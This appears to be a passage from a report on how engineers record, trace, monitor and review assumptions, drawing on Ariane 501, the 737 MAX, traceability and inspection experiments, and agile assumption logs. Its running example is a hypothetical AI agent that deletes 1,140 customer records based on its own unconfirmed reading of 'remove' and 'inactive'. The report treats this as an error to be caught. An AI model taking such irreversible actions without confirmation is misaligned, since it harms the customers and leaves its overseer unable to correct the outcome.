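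Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents an argument as a diagram. Goals are the claims, strategies explain how smaller claims support larger ones, and solutions are the evidence. The author can also attach nodes for context, justifications and assumptions. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines a GSN assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement accepted as true". A reviewer who sees an assumption node can therefore tell that the author knows the argument offers no evidence at that point. Safety cases for AI systems use similar devices. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which covers the argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, attaches an assumption as a side-claim.

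The *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), written for a British military aircraft, explains GSN with a small example. The main goal is to show that a subsystem's architecture is safe and suitable. One sub-goal is to show that the design is appropriate, which rests on the assumption that the specification is correct. A context node beside this sub-goal contains "Appropriate = ?", with a symbol showing that somebody still has to define the term.

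A context node can hold an interpretive choice, such as "inactive = no purchase in the last 12 months", and an assumption node can hold a domain assumption, such as A3. The two nodes roughly match the two kinds of assumption that an overseer has to check differently. The question mark is also useful because it records that a term has no settled meaning yet. Most of the other formats have no standard way to record this.

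The Tornado example also shows that the assumption in a node can be too broad to be useful. A reviewer who reads "The specification is correct" would hardly know what to check. The designers of the reverse-thrust software could have written the same sentence, and it would not have made anyone think about wheels sliding on a wet runway.

### Links between assumptions and the work

An assumption in a list is hard to act on if nobody knows what depends on it. Engineers therefore record links between requirements, decisions, assumptions and the parts of the work that depend on them, a practice called traceability. They usually keep these links in a requirements database and add to them throughout a project.

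*Tailoring Traceability Information to Business Needs* (Arkley, Riddle and Brookes, 2006) describes a team at the defence company BAE Systems that linked each requirement to three things: the tests and test results that showed the product met it, the parts of the design that would have to change if the requirement changed, and the decisions made because of it. The team also recorded who had made each decision.

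A table like the following could do the same for the mailing list:

| Assumption | Origin | Work that depends on it | What to do if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: "inactive" means no purchase in the last 12 months | The word "inactive" in the request | The date condition in the query, and so the choice of all 1,140 customers | Ask the manager for the right definition and select again from the original list |
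| A2: "remove" means delete the record | The word "remove" in the request | The delete command | Restore all 1,140 records and stop mailings to those customers instead |
| A3: the orders table holds every purchase | The agent's choice of the orders table as its source | The query's test for a recent purchase | Look up the 1,140 customers in the shop records and restore those who bought recently |
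| A4: dates in the table are in UTC | The agent's reading of the date column | The exact cut-off time in the query | Recheck customers whose last purchase was within a few hours of the cut-off |

The manager can use the table in either direction. If she learns that the shops have their own tills, she can find A3 and see which customers to look up. If a colleague later wonders why the query contains a 12-month limit, she can trace it back to the word "inactive" and see that the limit was the agent's idea.

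The last column also helps her decide what to check first. She might check A2 before A4, because a false A2 would affect every deleted record rather than a handful of customers. But if the agent hadn't considered that the company might have shops, it might have left out A3, and the query would appear to depend only on the definition of "inactive".

### No agreed definition

These practices have developed separately, and researchers have not settled what should count as an assumption. Before they studied code comments, Yang and Liang worked on a systematic mapping study, a structured literature survey. It covered 134 studies of assumptions in software development, published between 2001 and 2015 in 94 journals, conferences and other venues. Only 21 of the studies defined the concept. More than half of the tools the survey identified were for assume-guarantee reasoning, a mathematical method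 that proves a component correct if its surroundings behave in a stated way. Assumptions in that sense are formal statements that a program can process, unlike most of what a developer takes for granted.

Yang and Liang (2017), in *Architectural assumptions and their management in industry*, found that software architects, too, disagree about what an assumption is, though they make assumptions frequently. One person may regard something as an assumption that another regards as a design decision. *An Exploratory Study on Automatic Identification of Assumptions* (2024) adds that an assumption can turn into something else during a project. For instance, once the manager confirms A1, it becomes part of the requirement.

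The lack of a definition is a serious problem for anyone comparing logs, because a longer log may only reflect a broader idea of what to include. It matters less to someone checking one piece of work. The manager needs to know that the agent deleted the records and could have done otherwise, but she doesn't need to know whether the deletion was an assumption or a decision. Wu's third condition, that an alternative would also have satisfied the request but given a different result, is a more useful test for her than either label.

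### Who does the writing and who benefits

Engineers have had these methods for decades, yet surveys repeatedly find that they record traceability information poorly. Arkley and Riddle (2005) blame a lack of direct benefit to developers, which leaves the links incomplete, inaccurate and out of date. A developer who has just made an assumption remembers it and gains little by writing it down. The benefit goes to a tester, a maintainer or a customer, perhaps years later. Teams cut this kind of work first when time is short, as *HCI in the software process* observes of design rationale.

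*Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988) describes the same problem outside documentation, in software for group work generally. An automatic meeting scheduler, for example, saves time for the manager who calls the meeting, but it works only if all the subordinates keep electronic calendars, which many would not otherwise do. Grudin's preferred remedy is to make sure everyone who does the work also benefits from it.

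That remedy worked for the BAE Systems team, a group of only four or five engineers who produced variants of one product, entered the links by hand and used them themselves. When a customer sent a draft specification in May 2002, they could tell within a month that about 40% of the requirements were new, 40% were unchanged and 20% needed minor changes. They also identified which tests they could reuse with few or no changes, including 65% of the high-level tests. The links protected them from customers who tried to impose changes without discussion, and the customer would accept the product only when the links showed that every requirement had passed its tests. Arkley and colleagues credit the system with higher profits but give no figures, and one of them worked for the company. Because the team built variants of the same product, it also had more reason than most to consult its earlier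 work.

Writing records takes people much less effort when an agent does it, because the agent can produce an entry in seconds and isn't under deadline pressure. Developers already use AI this way. In a discussion that van Heesch and colleagues held with 22 people at a software conference in July 2026, several participants named writing ADRs as one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI. An agent can also draft records from conversations that people were having anyway. In *GADR*, da Silva and Gama (2026) gave a team of agents the transcripts of five real project meetings, and the resulting ADRs captured most of the decisions that experts had identified. A transcript is less likely to reveal assumptions that everyone in the room shared, because nobody needs to say them aloud.

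Reading the entries still takes time, and may take more than before. Grudin's study of recorded voice messages is a closer parallel than the meeting scheduler. Speaking a message is quicker than typing it, but the listener can't skim it and has to hear it all to be sure that it contains nothing important. Similarly, an agent can write forty entries in a minute, but the overseer needs longer to read them. van Heesch and colleagues warn of "fly-by approval", in which people who are often asked for confirmation agree without thinking, as they do with cookie notices on websites. This was their interpretation of the discussion, and they did not measure how often it happens.

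Writing a record is also useful in itself, because people who have to justify a choice may think about it more carefully and notice an alternative. If an agent writes the justification, the overseer does not get this benefit, and the agent may not either. Some developers prefer to do the thinking beforehand. One participant in the discussion had found that an agent given a one-line prompt "assumes things that I thought a different way", and so usually began with a detailed plan. This prevents some bad guesses, but the human has to do the writing.

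Agents can benefit from their own records, which makes them more like the BAE Systems engineers. Participants told van Heesch and colleagues that ADRs now serve as a memory for agents, which otherwise forget a project's decisions between sessions. Such a record is more likely to stay in use, but an error in it can also spread. If the agent writes that the orders table holds every purchase, it may read this as an established fact in its next session and build on it. The status field in Nygard's format could prevent this by marking anything the people concerned have not yet agreed to as "proposed". The field protects the manager only if the agent cannot change "proposed" to "accepted" without asking her.

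## How do engineers find out that an assumption no longer holds?

An assumption can be true when someone records it and false a year later. Van Lamsweerde notes that assumptions tend to be volatile because the world around a system keeps changing. Suppose the retailer in the mailing list example sold only online when the agent recorded assumption A3, that the orders table holds every purchase. A3 would have been true until the company opened its first shop. The opening would not have changed the log or the code, so an agent that read the entry afterwards would have had no reason to doubt it.

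A recorded assumption can also be false from the start, and engineers can miss this if nobody tests it under the conditions that matter. Investigations of two aerospace failures show how both problems occur.

### Ariane 501: an assumption that outlived its rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault lay in the software of the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. This software was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

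One function in this software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, the function kept running for a while after lift-off to allow a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 had no use for that feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might not fit when converted, but protected only four to limit the computer's workload. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, reasoning that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

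On Ariane 4, the value stayed within the limit. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value became too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed for the same reason a moment earlier.

The project partners had made the decision jointly. But the source code gave no reason for it, and the project had so much documentation that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The Board also praised the completeness and traceability of the project's documents, so good record-keeping in general did not make this assumption easy to find.

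Nobody tested the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory either, because the partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. Simulations of the whole flight used a software model in place of the real unit, partly because the engineers already considered the unit fully qualified. The Board found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the failure. It recommended that reviewers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives, and that they judge the substance of arguments instead of only checking that verifications had been done.

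### The 737 MAX: assumptions tested without the alarms

The relevant assumptions about the Boeing 737 MAX were much easier to find. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when either of two sensors indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly.

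The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing had made, based on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA):

- Pilots readily recognise an input they did not command, and can counteract it by using the flight controls normally.
- Doing so takes no exceptional skill or strength.
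- Pilots act immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls.
- Trained crews follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models. Relying on them, it classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and this classification determined the safety requirements the design had to meet.

Boeing tested how pilots would respond by moving the stabiliser (the part of the tail that MCAS controls) in a simulator, as MCAS would have done. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the controls getting heavier. But the test did not simulate the sensor fault that caused this movement in flight. The fault also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of several alarms to deal with first, and they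 did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing had tested the four recorded assumptions under easier conditions than the crews faced. The test left out the other alarms, so it depended on another assumption, that pilots would respond in much the same way with or without them. The safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not mention those alarms, so a reader would have had trouble noticing the omission.

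The two cases therefore call for different remedies. The Ariane engineers needed to record their assumption where a reviewer could find it, and to require someone to check it again before using the software on another rocket. Boeing's four assumptions were already in official guidance, so a clearer record would have changed little, and what they needed was a more realistic test. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop better methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and then re-examine the ones its guidance allows.

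### Obstacle analysis

Engineers can search for conditions that would make an assumption false before anything goes wrong. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, call such a condition an obstacle. It must meet two tests: together with what engineers know about the domain, it implies that the assumption is false, and nothing they know about the domain rules it out. The analysis goes as follows for the reverse-thrust software, which assumed that a plane moving on the runway has turning wheels:

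1. Negate the assumption. The plane is moving on the runway, but its wheels are not turning.
2. List what must be true for the assumption to hold, and suppose that each condition fails. Wheels turn only if they are down, are not blocked and are not sliding on water. This gives three obstacles.
3. Discard any obstacle that cannot occur.
4. Ask whether the assumption would hold if none of the remaining obstacles occurred. If not, the list is incomplete.
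5. Estimate how likely and how serious each obstacle is, and choose a response.

Step 4 depends on what the analysts know. If they had never heard of aquaplaning, they would find only two obstacles and might think they had finished. Anyone analysing the Ariane software would have needed to know the new rocket's trajectory, which the specification did not include.

Van Lamsweerde gives an example in which the obstacle comes from an apparently unrelated part of the system. A car's software releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. But starting the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the car could release its handbrake when the driver doesn't want to move. The engineers could make the software ignore the engine's speed while the air conditioning is on, or have the driver press a button.

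Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe several ways to respond to an obstacle. The table shows how they apply to A3, where the obstacle is that shop tills record sales in a separate system.

| Response | What it could mean for the mailing list |
|---|---|
| Reach the goal another way | Ask customers whether they still want the emails |
| Give the task to someone else | Have a person with access to both sales systems draw up the list |
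| Prevent the obstacle | Copy shop sales into the orders table every night |
| Weaken the goal | Promise only to keep customers who have bought something online |
| Make the obstacle rarer | Give a discount to shop customers who order online instead |
| Repair the damage afterwards | Restore a customer's record when a shop sale turns up |
| Limit the damage | Stop the mailings but keep the record |
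| Do nothing | Accept that the company will lose some active customers |

The method produces options, but choosing between them requires a separate analysis of risks and costs. Some options work even if nobody knows why the assumption failed. For example, keeping the records would limit the damage whether the missing purchases came from a shop, a telephone order or a failed import.

When an assumption about people fails, instructing them to behave as assumed may not be enough. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA required the flight manual to describe the symptoms of the sensor fault and instruct pilots to follow the existing procedure. Recorded data from the second crash suggest that the crew switched off the electric trim, as the procedure requires, but that it was on again shortly before the crash. The NTSB recommended changing the design, procedures or training where needed to make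 pilots less likely to depart from the assumed response, and to reduce the danger if they do.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried their method on a London ambulance dispatch system that had failed twice in late 1992. The obstacles they found covered the problems that had occurred in those failures and many that had not. However, they had reconstructed the system's goals from the official inquiry into the failures, so they may have benefited from hindsight.

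### Monitors and signposts

Engineers cannot remove every obstacle in advance. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest leaving some to a monitor, which watches the running system and triggers a response when an obstacle occurs or becomes likely. But a monitor can check an assumption only through what it can observe.

Their nuclear plant example shows one way around this. Operators should block safety injection only when the plant is starting up or cooling down, and the software can't observe whether it is in either phase. But the software can measure water pressure, which never exceeds a certain level during these phases, so it can ignore the block button above that level. It would still accept a mistaken press at a lower pressure.

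A monitor for A3 can't detect a missing shop sale if it reads only the orders table. It also needs a source that doesn't depend on the assumption, such as the company's accounts. If the accounts show sales of €500,000 in a month and the orders table shows €380,000, the table is probably incomplete.

Detecting the problem is also not enough if the response is wrong. The Ariane software detected that the number would not fit, but its specification then required the processor to shut down. The designers were thinking of random hardware faults, which a backup unit can handle. A backup running the same software offered no protection against a design error. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board pointed out that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates instead.

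Monitors often detect a problem only after the assumption has failed. In assumption-based planning, a long-range planning method that originated at the RAND Corporation, planners also choose signposts in advance and watch for them. Signposts are events or thresholds that indicate an assumption is becoming doubtful. A signpost for A3 might be the company signing a lease on a shop or ordering its first tills. Someone could then correct the entry months before the first shop sale.

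Obstacle analysis can help engineers find signposts. Van Lamsweerde and Letier look for a condition that must last for some time before the obstacle can occur. For example, an intruder may have to remain undetected in a computer system for a while before corrupting any information, so detecting the intruder quickly prevents the corruption.

A possible signpost appeared on the flight before the first 737 MAX crash, when a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. The captain switched the electric trim off, on and off again, landed safely and reported several of the alerts to an engineer. The NTSB counts this among the flights on which pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. With a suitable signpost in place, the captain's report could have raised doubts about Boeing's assumptions as well as the instruments, though probably not in time for the next flight.

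### Working out which conclusions lose their support

When an assumption fails, someone has to find everything that depends on it. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) presents a way to automate this search. A truth maintenance system (TMS) works alongside a program that solves problems by trying out alternatives. The TMS records the conclusions the program draws and tracks which ones are currently supported.

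Earlier systems recorded only the immediate reasons for each conclusion, so finding the assumptions behind it meant tracing a chain of reasons. De Kleer's system also stores the assumptions themselves, using three kinds of record:

- A justification records that a conclusion follows from certain other statements.
- An environment is a set of assumptions.
- A label is the list of environments from which a conclusion follows, given all the justifications so far. The system leaves out any environment that contradicts itself, and any that contains a smaller one on the same list.

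A conclusion holds under a given set of assumptions if at least one environment in its label is a subset of that set. This makes it easy to see which conclusions still hold when someone withdraws an assumption.

The mailing list agent assumed that "inactive" means no purchase in 12 months (A1), "remove" means delete (A2), the orders table holds every purchase (A3) and its dates are in UTC (A4). Suppose it also assumed that every account marked "closed" belongs to a customer who asked for deletion (A5). The labels would then look like this:

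| Conclusion | Immediate reasons | Label |
|---|---|---|
| C1: the woman with the coat has bought nothing in the last 12 months | Her latest order in the table is 14 months old; A3 | {A3} |
| C2: she should get no more mailings | C1; A1 | {A1, A3} |
| C3: the agent should delete her record | C2; A2 | {A1, A2, A3} |
| C4: the agent should delete the record of a man whose last order was two hours before the cut-off | His order date; A1; A2; A3; A4 | {A1, A2, A3, A4} |
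| C5: the agent should delete the record of a customer with a closed account and no order for three years | Either the age of the order with A1, A2 and A3, or the closed account with A5 | {A1, A2, A3} or {A5} |

The system builds each label from the labels of the reasons. C2 follows from C1 and A1, so its label combines {A3} with {A1}. A4 is missing from the first three labels because a difference of a few hours cannot matter when an order is 14 months old.

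If the manager withdraws A3, C1 to C4 lose their support, but {A5} still supports C5. If she withdraws A2 instead, C3 and C4 lose their support but C2 does not. The woman should therefore still get no mailings, but the agent had no good reason to delete her record. Withdrawing A1 removes support for C2, C3 and C4, and withdrawing A4 removes support only for C4.

A conclusion that has lost its support may still be true. Most of the 1,140 customers may have bought nothing for a year, so somebody has to check. The system also can't reverse an action such as a deletion. But it keeps the justifications, so if a check confirms A3, the system restores the conclusions and the agent doesn't have to work them out again.

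The system can also hold assumptions that contradict each other. Suppose another agent had assumed that the returns department needs every customer's record for two years after a purchase, which conflicts with deleting the woman's record after 14 months. De Kleer's system would record the conflicting combination as a "nogood" and stop supporting conclusions that need the whole combination, but keep those that need only part of it. Somebody would still have to decide which assumption to give up.

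One drawback is that each new assumption doubles the number of possible combinations, and labels can become very long in complicated problems. A more serious drawback for agents is that the labels are accurate only if the justifications are. If the agent derived C1 from the orders table without citing A3, the system would treat C1 as true under all circumstances, even after A3 was withdrawn.

### What an agent would need between sessions

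An agent that starts each session without remembering the last, as in Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests, can only use what it finds in the log. The methods above suggest that each entry needs an owner who can confirm or withdraw the assumption, a test or trigger for looking at it again, and a list of dependents. In the example, the entries might contain the following:

| Entry | Owner | Test or trigger | Dependents |
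|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Marketing manager | Someone uses "inactive" in a different sense | The deletion list; a later report on the average spending of active customers |
| A2 | Marketing manager | Her answer before the first deletion; later, a request for a deleted record | The delete command; the backup the company needs to keep |
| A3 | Head of finance | Monthly comparison with the accounts; plans for a new shop | The deletion list; the spending report |
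| A4 | Database administrator | A test order, repeated after each change of database | Customers near the cut-off |

The owner should be someone who would hear about the change. The marketing manager cares most about A4's effects, but nobody is likely to tell her when the company moves its database to another server. An owner can also be too close to an assumption to question it, which is one reason the Ariane Board wanted reviews to include people from outside the project.

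An assumption's list of dependents needs to include work from later sessions. If a second agent uses the deletion list to calculate average spending, it should add its report to the dependents of A1 and A3. Otherwise the manager may correct the mailing list but keep using the wrong average. When an owner withdraws an assumption, an agent could use the list of dependents to find which results to recalculate or which code to regenerate.

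Somebody also has to run the tests. An agent that works only on request won't notice a new shop between sessions, so a scheduled program or a person would have to watch for the trigger and mark the entry as doubtful. At the start of a session, the agent could check the entries its new task depends on, which would be faster than checking the whole log. Reuse should always trigger a check, even if no date has passed and no alarm has gone off. If the company's branch in another country asks for the same clean-up, the agent should test A3 and A4 against that branch's database before it runs the old query.

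## Which of these practices have been shown to catch errors?

Researchers have tested traceability and inspection in controlled experiments, but the evidence for the other practices comes mostly from single projects and engineers' opinions. Few of these studies counted false assumptions. Most counted faults in a document, defects in a program or correct solutions to a task, and only some of the errors behind these counts would have started with a false assumption.

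### Traceability

*Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015), by Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed, describes an experiment in which 71 people repeated real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects, with traceability links for only half of the tasks. With links, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The 50% is a relative increase, such as from 40 correct solutions per 100 tasks to 60.

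The participants received the links ready-made, so the comparison left out the work of creating and maintaining them. Arkley and Riddle attribute poor links to the fact that the people who write them get little in return, and that would still be true in a team that had read these results. The participants also sketched their solutions on paper, because Mäder and Egyed wanted to measure how well people solved the problems regardless of their programming skills. This meant that nobody could run a solution and discover that it was wrong. On a real project, tests would have exposed some of the wrong solutions, so the difference in the finished code might have been smaller.

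The links themselves seem to have made the difference, not just the software that displayed them. In a related experiment, reported in Mäder and Egyed's *Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability?*, 52 people used the same navigation tool for every task but had links for only half the tasks. Without any training, people made better changes when they had links, and they moved through the code differently.

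*The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) also summarises a follow-up study of medium to large open-source projects, which Mäder carried out with Patrick Rempel. For each component of a program, they measured how far the existing links supported a development activity, and compared this with the number of defects in the component. Mäder concludes that traceability significantly affects the defect rate, but his summary doesn't give the size of the effect. The study has the advantage of using links from real projects, but the links weren't assigned at random. Careful developers may keep better links and also write fewer defects, so the lower defect rate may be due to their care rather than to the links.

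The errors a link can catch depend on what it connects. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes experience at a large telecommunications company. It explains that links between requirements and tests are necessary to measure how much of the requirements the tests cover, while links between code and tests help engineers work out what a change will affect. Neither kind of link would have shown the marketing manager that assumption A3 was false and that the orders table did not hold every purchase.

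### Inspection

In an inspection, a small team reads a design or a program closely to find errors, usually before anyone has tested it. Michael Fagan developed the best-known procedure at IBM. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, from 1976, describes how a team inspects a design:

1. A moderator, preferably from another project, brings together the designer, the programmer who will write the code, and a tester.
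2. Each of them studies the design alone, after looking at which kinds of error recent inspections have found most often.
3. At a meeting of at most two hours, one person, usually the programmer, explains how they will implement the design. The others point out errors. The moderator notes each one and doesn't let the team search for solutions.
4. The designer or programmer corrects the errors, and the moderator checks that none remain.

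The third step is the most likely to expose an interpretive choice, because the designer hears what somebody else took the design to mean.

Fagan's most detailed results come from the insurance company Aetna, where two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit testing found another 8. The acceptance test and six months of use revealed no more, so inspections had found 82% of the known errors. About half of the errors that inspections found were logic errors, mostly things the designers had left out. The project took 46.5 programmer-days, including the meetings, compared with an estimate of 62.

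Fagan studied inspections of part of an operating system at IBM. In later testing, the inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than a comparable sample reviewed in walk-throughs, which are less formal. Programmers were also 23% more productive in the coding stage than without inspections. Per thousand lines, the design inspection saved a net 94 hours and the code inspection saved 51, but a third inspection, of the unit tests, took 20 hours more than it saved.

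These were real programs, but each result comes from a single piece of work. At Aetna, Fagan compared the time taken with an automatic estimate, not with a second team doing the same job. He warned that the IBM figures could not represent every situation. The 82% also leaves out any error that nobody found. Fagan counted deviations from the specification as errors, so a program that followed a mistaken specification could look correct unless somebody on the team knew what the customer expected.

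Inspections may also work less well in ordinary use. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), Fagan complains that companies often carry them out poorly and get results that are positive but well below what inspections could achieve. He was still developing his own version of the procedure, so he had some interest in blaming poor execution rather than the method.

Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, tested what reviewers should do while they read. They gave teams of three the requirements documents for two control systems. One monitored the water level in a steam-generating plant, and its document contained 42 known faults. The other was a car's cruise control, with 26. The researchers had not planted any of the faults deliberately. Each reviewer read alone for up to two hours, and then the team met for up to two hours to combine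 its findings. Porter and Votta first ran the experiment with 48 graduate students, and then repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. The teams used three methods:

- **Ad hoc:** every reviewer looks for every kind of fault, with only a list of fault types for guidance.
- **Checklist:** every reviewer works through the same detailed questions, drawn from checklists that companies use.
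- **Scenario:** each reviewer follows a different procedure for finding one class of fault. One looks for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

On average, the teams found the following shares of the known faults:

| Method | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control | Students, water level | Students, cruise control |
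|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 24% | 27% | 43% | 31% |
| Checklist | 17% | 15% | 41% | 24% |
| Scenario | 43% | 33% | 57% | 45% |

The scenario teams found the most faults in every column, although their procedures covered only about half of the faults the checklist did. The checklist was standard practice in industry, but it didn't help, and professionals who used it did worse than those who had only the list of fault types. A question such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" raises a possible problem but gives the reviewer no method for checking it.

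The meetings added nothing overall. The professional teams found 5.0% of the known faults for the first time at a meeting, but failed to report 6.7% that a member had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that reviewers forgot some faults and let their colleagues talk them out of others.

The professional results rest on only four inspections per method, and the documents were shorter and more formal than most in industry. The same method did best among the students, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Still, even the professional teams using scenarios missed 62% of the faults on average. Porter and Votta's list of fault types also included missing information about the environment, where A3 would probably belong, but none of the three scenarios targeted that category.

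### Ambiguous requirements

Reviewers can also search specifically for ambiguity. In controlled experiments with students at two German universities, teams of three who spent 4.5 hours in total found 18% of the ambiguities in a requirements document with a general technique and 25% with one designed for that kind of system. Students who turned the document into a formal model noticed only 9%, but they interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly. Readers often pick the intended meaning, so a long list of ambiguities may contain few that would lead to a wrong program.

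*Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (de Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) examines how much harm ambiguity did to a failed Dutch project. The project, a complex data-processing system, took more than 40,000 hours instead of the planned 10,000. It was cancelled in May 2009, after independent testers had found over 100 blocking problems. The contractor thought ambiguous requirements had caused many of these problems. This seemed plausible, because when three experienced engineers wrote down what they took 102 of the requirements to mean, they disagreed about 66.

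De Bruijn and Dekkers then analysed 40 of the most serious problems. They attributed a problem to ambiguity only if the program satisfied one valid reading of a requirement, the testers had rejected it because of another, and clearer wording would have prevented the disagreement. They excluded cases where the testers merely preferred another solution. Only one problem qualified. The document asked for batch programs to finish "within a reasonable time frame", and the contractor spent about 550 hours making them faster without learning exactly how fast they had to be.

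People had probably resolved many of the other ambiguities by talking. The contractor knew from the start that the requirements were unclear, held 180 hours of workshops with the customer to clarify them, and wrote an elaborate design. Testing gave people another chance to notice that they had read a requirement differently, as it did with the batch programs. De Bruijn and Dekkers think the greater danger is a reader who settles on one meaning without realising there was another. They speculate that ambiguity might do more harm in a document that looks well written, because developers would be less inclined to question it.

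This was one project, and the same two researchers designed the analysis and judged the causes. But Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*.

In the Dutch project, more problems involved missing requirements than ambiguous ones. De Bruijn and Dekkers classed 27 of the 40 problems as incorrect implementation because the contractor had accepted that the program was at fault. When they looked more closely at 13 of these, they found no matching requirement for nine. Five other problems also had no matching requirement, so at least 14 of the 40 concerned something the document did not specify, compared with one that came from ambiguous wording. Many of the 14 may have been matters of taste, since the contractor had considerable freedom over the design. Still, a search for ambiguous sentences alone would have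 missed them all.

De Bruijn and Dekkers also tried rewriting five of the ambiguous requirements. This took about half a day and made four of them unambiguous, but increased their average length from 25 words to 46. If about two-thirds of the document's 279 requirements were ambiguous, as in the sample, rewriting them at that rate would have taken around 18 days, which is little for a project of this size. However, nobody checked whether the new wording expressed what the customer wanted. An engineer who rewrites "inactive customers" as "customers with no purchase in the last 12 months" has removed the ambiguity, but may have chosen the wrong meaning.

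Asking the customer avoids that problem and can uncover more than the intended meaning. Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) point out in *Interview Review* that an ambiguity noticed during an interview gives the analyst a reason to ask further questions, and the answers may reveal tacit knowledge. If the agent had asked the marketing manager what "inactive" meant, she might have mentioned customers who buy in the shops.

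### Recorded reasons

The evidence for recording the reasons behind requirements and decisions is weaker. *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability* (2022) examines links from requirements back to their origins. These links overlap with design rationale when they lead to the reason for a requirement. The paper reviews earlier research and reports a qualitative survey of practitioners who document or use such links. The benefits depended strongly on the people, their tasks and the project.

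This makes sense, because newcomers need the reasons more than the people who made the decisions do. But this kind of survey, like the feedback on Nygard's decision records, can't show how many mistakes the records prevented.

### Three months with an assumption log

In 2008, Ireo Ostacchini tried out an assumption log with the small software team he managed at an engineering consultancy. The team used agile development, working in short cycles with little documentation. Each week from April to June, he looked for new, changed and failed assumptions and entered them in a simple database (Ostacchini and Wermelinger, *Managing assumptions during agile development*, 2009).

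Each entry described an assumption in plain English, with ratings of how stable it was and how much harm its failure would do. It also recorded where the assumption came from, whether anyone had stated it and what action to take. Reference numbers could link the entry to tasks and code changes.

One failed assumption was that staff could receive pictures from the company's image library as zip files attached to emails. It had seemed very stable, and nobody had written it down, but a Microsoft Office update blocked these attachments. This did little harm because the team could deliver the pictures through network folders instead.

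Ostacchini recorded 50 assumptions, of which 33 failed. Sixteen failed during the trial, and he reconstructed the other 17 from the three months before it for comparison. The number of failures barely changed, but a log should be judged by whether it gives the team some warning and reduces the harm, since it couldn't have stopped Microsoft from updating Office.

Ostacchini and Wermelinger expected to see fewer failures of high-impact assumptions, because the team would have dealt with the danger in time, and fewer failures of assumptions that nobody had identified beforehand. Only the second decrease appeared, and it is weak evidence of a benefit, because a log that starts empty will contain more of the assumptions that later fail as it fills up. Of the 16 assumptions that failed during the trial, the team had logged only two beforehand. None of the 11 assumptions that the team made during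 the trial had failed by the end, so three months was too short to tell whether recording new assumptions promptly would help.

The ratings did not reliably show which assumptions needed attention. On a scale from 0 to 5, the failed assumptions that came from management decisions had an average stability of 4.6 before they failed and an average impact of 3.0 afterwards. For those that came from specifications, the averages were 3.6 and 1.45. Checking the least stable assumptions first would have tended to leave the most harmful ones until last. Four of the five failed management assumptions had also been implicit. The sample was small, and Ostacchini had to make some of the ratings after the assumptions had failed. The ratings also depended on who made them. A developer who worked closely with Ostacchini agreed with him almost perfectly about stability, while the department manager's ratings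 showed almost no relation to his.

The weekly search took Ostacchini more than three hours at first and less than two by the end. He had hoped to notice assumptions as they arose, but found this too difficult during meetings and mostly reconstructed them from documents afterwards. He gradually got better at it, and began to expose implicit assumptions in meetings without setting out to. The team nevertheless stopped using the log, partly because there was little clear evidence that it helped. Ostacchini and Wermelinger also could not tell which of the recorded actions the team would have taken anyway. As with the Assumptions Management System, the people who designed the method also judged how well it worked.

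### What could carry over to agents

The traceability results seem the most likely to apply to AI agents, because the benefit went to the people who used the links. An agent starting a new session is much like someone maintaining an unfamiliar program. The links might save it less time, since it can search a whole project in seconds, but they could still help it avoid mistakes like the redesign of the decorators in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment.

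The links would have to be accurate, though. Rempel and Mäder (2016), in *A quality model for the systematic assessment of requirements traceability*, observe that in practice people create and maintain links, and they make mistakes. An agent will make mistakes too, and a wrong or missing link could lead the next agent to assume wrongly that a change is safe. The experiments with ready-made links don't measure that risk.

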